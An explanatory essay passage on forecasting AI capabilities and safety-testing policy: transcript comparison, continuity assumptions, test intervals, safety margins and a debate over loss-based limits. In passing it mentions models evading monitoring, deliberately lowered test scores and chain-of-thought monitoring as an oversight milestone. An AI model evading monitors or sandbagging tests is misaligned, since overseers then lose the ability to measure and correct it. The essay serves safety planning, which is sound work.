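Comparing transcripts in pairs cut the error by a factor of 5.3 and was the only method that clearly beat the baseline overall. That factor makes the method look better than it is, because the baseline assumes no progress from one half-year to the next. Extending the trend would probably beat the baseline too. The advantage of pairwise comparison was statistically clear in coding and computer security. In science and mathematics it still had the lowest error, but the advantage was not statistically clear.

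Hiding the model's reasoning increased the error roughly threefold or more in coding, science and computer security. Developers of closed models often hide the reasoning, but pairwise comparison still beat the baseline on all six closed models tested in coding, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

Comparing models by their transcripts failed in early 2025, when it would have been most useful. In mathematics, it badly underestimated the ability of five of the first reasoning models, with an error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 for three ordinary models. Removing the reasoning text only about halved the error, so the length or unfamiliar style of that text can't fully explain it. Transcripts can therefore help compare models trained in similar ways after a test has saturated, but forecasts and safety plans still need an allowance for new training methods.

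### Gradual progress or a mystery box

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) assumes "approximate continuity", that is, that general capabilities will not make large, discontinuous jumps if inputs such as compute and research effort grow fairly gradually. Shah and colleagues say AI progress so far does not look like the kind of jump that would defeat their plan, such as going in one step from current chatbots to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete.

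DeepMind can therefore test its safety methods on each generation and correct them as problems appear. It can also prepare for the abilities that might plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale, and leave planning for more powerful systems until later.

The assumption covers only general ability, so a single skill could still appear suddenly. It also depends on inputs growing gradually, and it does not limit how fast AI can improve in calendar time. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI will automate AI research and start a feedback loop, which would leave developers very little time to react. They therefore favor safety measures that developers can add quickly to existing training methods.

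In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), the AI researcher Samuel Bowman compared investing in a larger model to buying "a mystery box". The developer can expect valuable new abilities but can't predict with much confidence what they will be or what preparations they will require.

These views are compatible if one is about the general level and the other about particular skills. GPT-4 fits both, because it was within the expected range on the capability index, yet nobody outside OpenAI could have predicted that its essays would pass the bar exam while its AP English essays would not improve. In November 2026, Pachocki described much the same uncertainty at OpenAI. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting further transformative capabilities once loss falls to about 0.68 to 0.70. He adds that he doesn't know what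 they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

The first reasoning models are harder to reconcile with DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity. On the index, o1 scored nearly nine points above the earlier trend line, equal to about a year and a half of progress at the earlier rate. The change could have looked continuous to OpenAI, which had small-scale results from the new method, but not to outsiders. Approximate continuity is therefore a safer assumption for a developer with its own small-scale results than for a government or a rival that sees only finished models.

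A few more models that far above the trend, without a large increase in any known input, would be strong evidence against DeepMind's assumption. Bowman's view would be less convincing if developers registered forecasts for particular skills before training, included tasks on which smaller models scored near zero, and were right across several generations. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 on short programming problems was a start, but it left out the 15 hardest problems.

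A smooth index gives safety planners useful warning if serious harm requires broad competence. But if one skill is enough, such as finding a certain kind of security flaw, that skill could appear while the index stays on trend.

### How often to test, and how early to act

Developers can test a model during training and test again whenever training compute has grown by a set factor or a set time has passed. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements made after pre-training. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra compute. The policy also set a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and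 every three months of progress in post-training.

Those figures describe the original frameworks, which both companies have since revised several times. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* cites version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 2026, and version 3.1 of DeepMind's, from April 2026.

Ho and colleagues provide a way to judge how large a jump such intervals allow for. Within each of three families of Meta's Llama models, they compared models of different sizes trained by the same method. On average, a tenfold increase in compute added about 0.39 units of capability, or nine points on Epoch AI's scale.

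| Change | Approximate gain on the index |
|---|---|
| Fourfold increase in compute | 6 points |
| Sixfold increase in compute | 7 points |
| Three months of better methods, same compute | 2 points |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 8 points |
| GPT-4o to o1 | 14 points |

A sixfold margin would have covered nearly all of the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but only half of the gain from GPT-4o to o1. These figures are rough because the gain from a sixfold increase ranges from five to nine points across the three Llama families, and the yearly gain from better methods is even less certain.

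Effective compute should in principle include a change like o1, whose gain was equivalent to roughly a 20- to 30-fold increase in pre-training compute. But a developer can calculate that equivalent only after measuring the new method's effect. Developers can avoid this problem by testing at intervals during reinforcement learning, with a rule based on elapsed time as a backup.

The steepness of the safety test also matters. A fourfold increase in compute adds about 0.23 of Ho and colleagues' units. That would raise a score of 50% to 56% on a test with WinoGrande's slope of 1, but to 72% on a test as steep as the multiple-choice half of the bar exam, which has a slope of about 4. An interval between tests that is adequate for one danger can therefore be too long for another.

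A developer also has to act before a model reaches the threshold, because safeguards take time to build. Shah and colleagues propose defining a capability threshold, linking it to a measurable score, and using a forecast of when a model will reach it to schedule the safeguards. Suppose a safeguard takes six months to build and ability is rising at 14 points a year, Epoch AI's estimate for reasoning models. Work must then start at least seven points below the threshold. Adding five points for ordinary forecasting errors raises the margin to 12 points, and allowing for another surprise the size of o1 raises it to 21, which is a year and a half of progress at that rate.

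A margin this large is expensive because the developer will build some safeguards long before it needs them and some that it never needs. It is easier to justify for safeguards that are cheap or take a long time to build, and for irreversible harms.

Rules based only on pre-training compute would need the largest margins. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that planned AI laws in several countries relied largely on the assumption that more capable models come from bigger pre-training runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. Pre-training has improved again since then, but its compute remains a poor guide to ability. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the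 frontier.

### Should developers limit loss?

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity (a measure derived from loss) and other measurements. They would not exceed a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' chains of thought.

He argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction of text, so one measure could track general intelligence even if AI does most of the research. Loss also has an advantage over compute, because it falls when a developer finds a more efficient method. For that reason, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz called loss a much better basis for limits, though perhaps not exactly the right one.

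Kaplan replied on December 4 that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as a limit. The main one is that it doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. According to 凤凰网, he argued that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

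Kaplan also argues that developers could easily evade the limit by changing the training so that measured loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable. He adds that a limit on pre-training would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behavior. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica adds that Anthropic also worries that developers could use a pause in pre-training to find better training methods.

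Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because it is an average per token and, as Davidmanheim points out, Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120, the one that divides it into 100 tokens has a loss of 1.2, while the one that uses 150 has a loss of 0.8 and would seem closer to the limit. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would fix this, but developers would also have to agree on a text that none of them had trained on. Mowshowitz suggests that the numbers need not be comparable at first, because the change from one model to the next within a company matters most.

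Exam results from the jump to GPT-4 support Pachocki's case. GPT-4 did about as well on multiple-choice exams before post-training as after it, so a measure of pre-training would have captured most of that ability. Later results favor Kaplan. OpenAI's models went from failing the University of Tokyo's entrance exam to outscoring every human applicant on the science version, but their loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit on loss would not have slowed that rise.

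The results don't show that a capability index should replace loss, though. An index depends on tests that saturate, and a developer can tune a model to do well on them or deliberately make it score badly. Loss can also change before an index does. In 2026 it began falling much faster, with no matching break in Epoch AI's index. The faster fall may be an early sign of abilities that tests don't yet measure, or it may matter little for the tasks people care about.

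Kaplan proposes tracking loss along with a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He would combine these measures with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that developers wait for a time after training a new model before using it to build stronger ones.

Whatever measures developers choose, they will need to check them often. At the rate Cotra and Denain calculated for the years before 2026, OpenAI would have taken about 11 months to cross Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70. At the rate since February 2026, it would take about seven weeks, less than the three months between tests in Anthropic's original policy.
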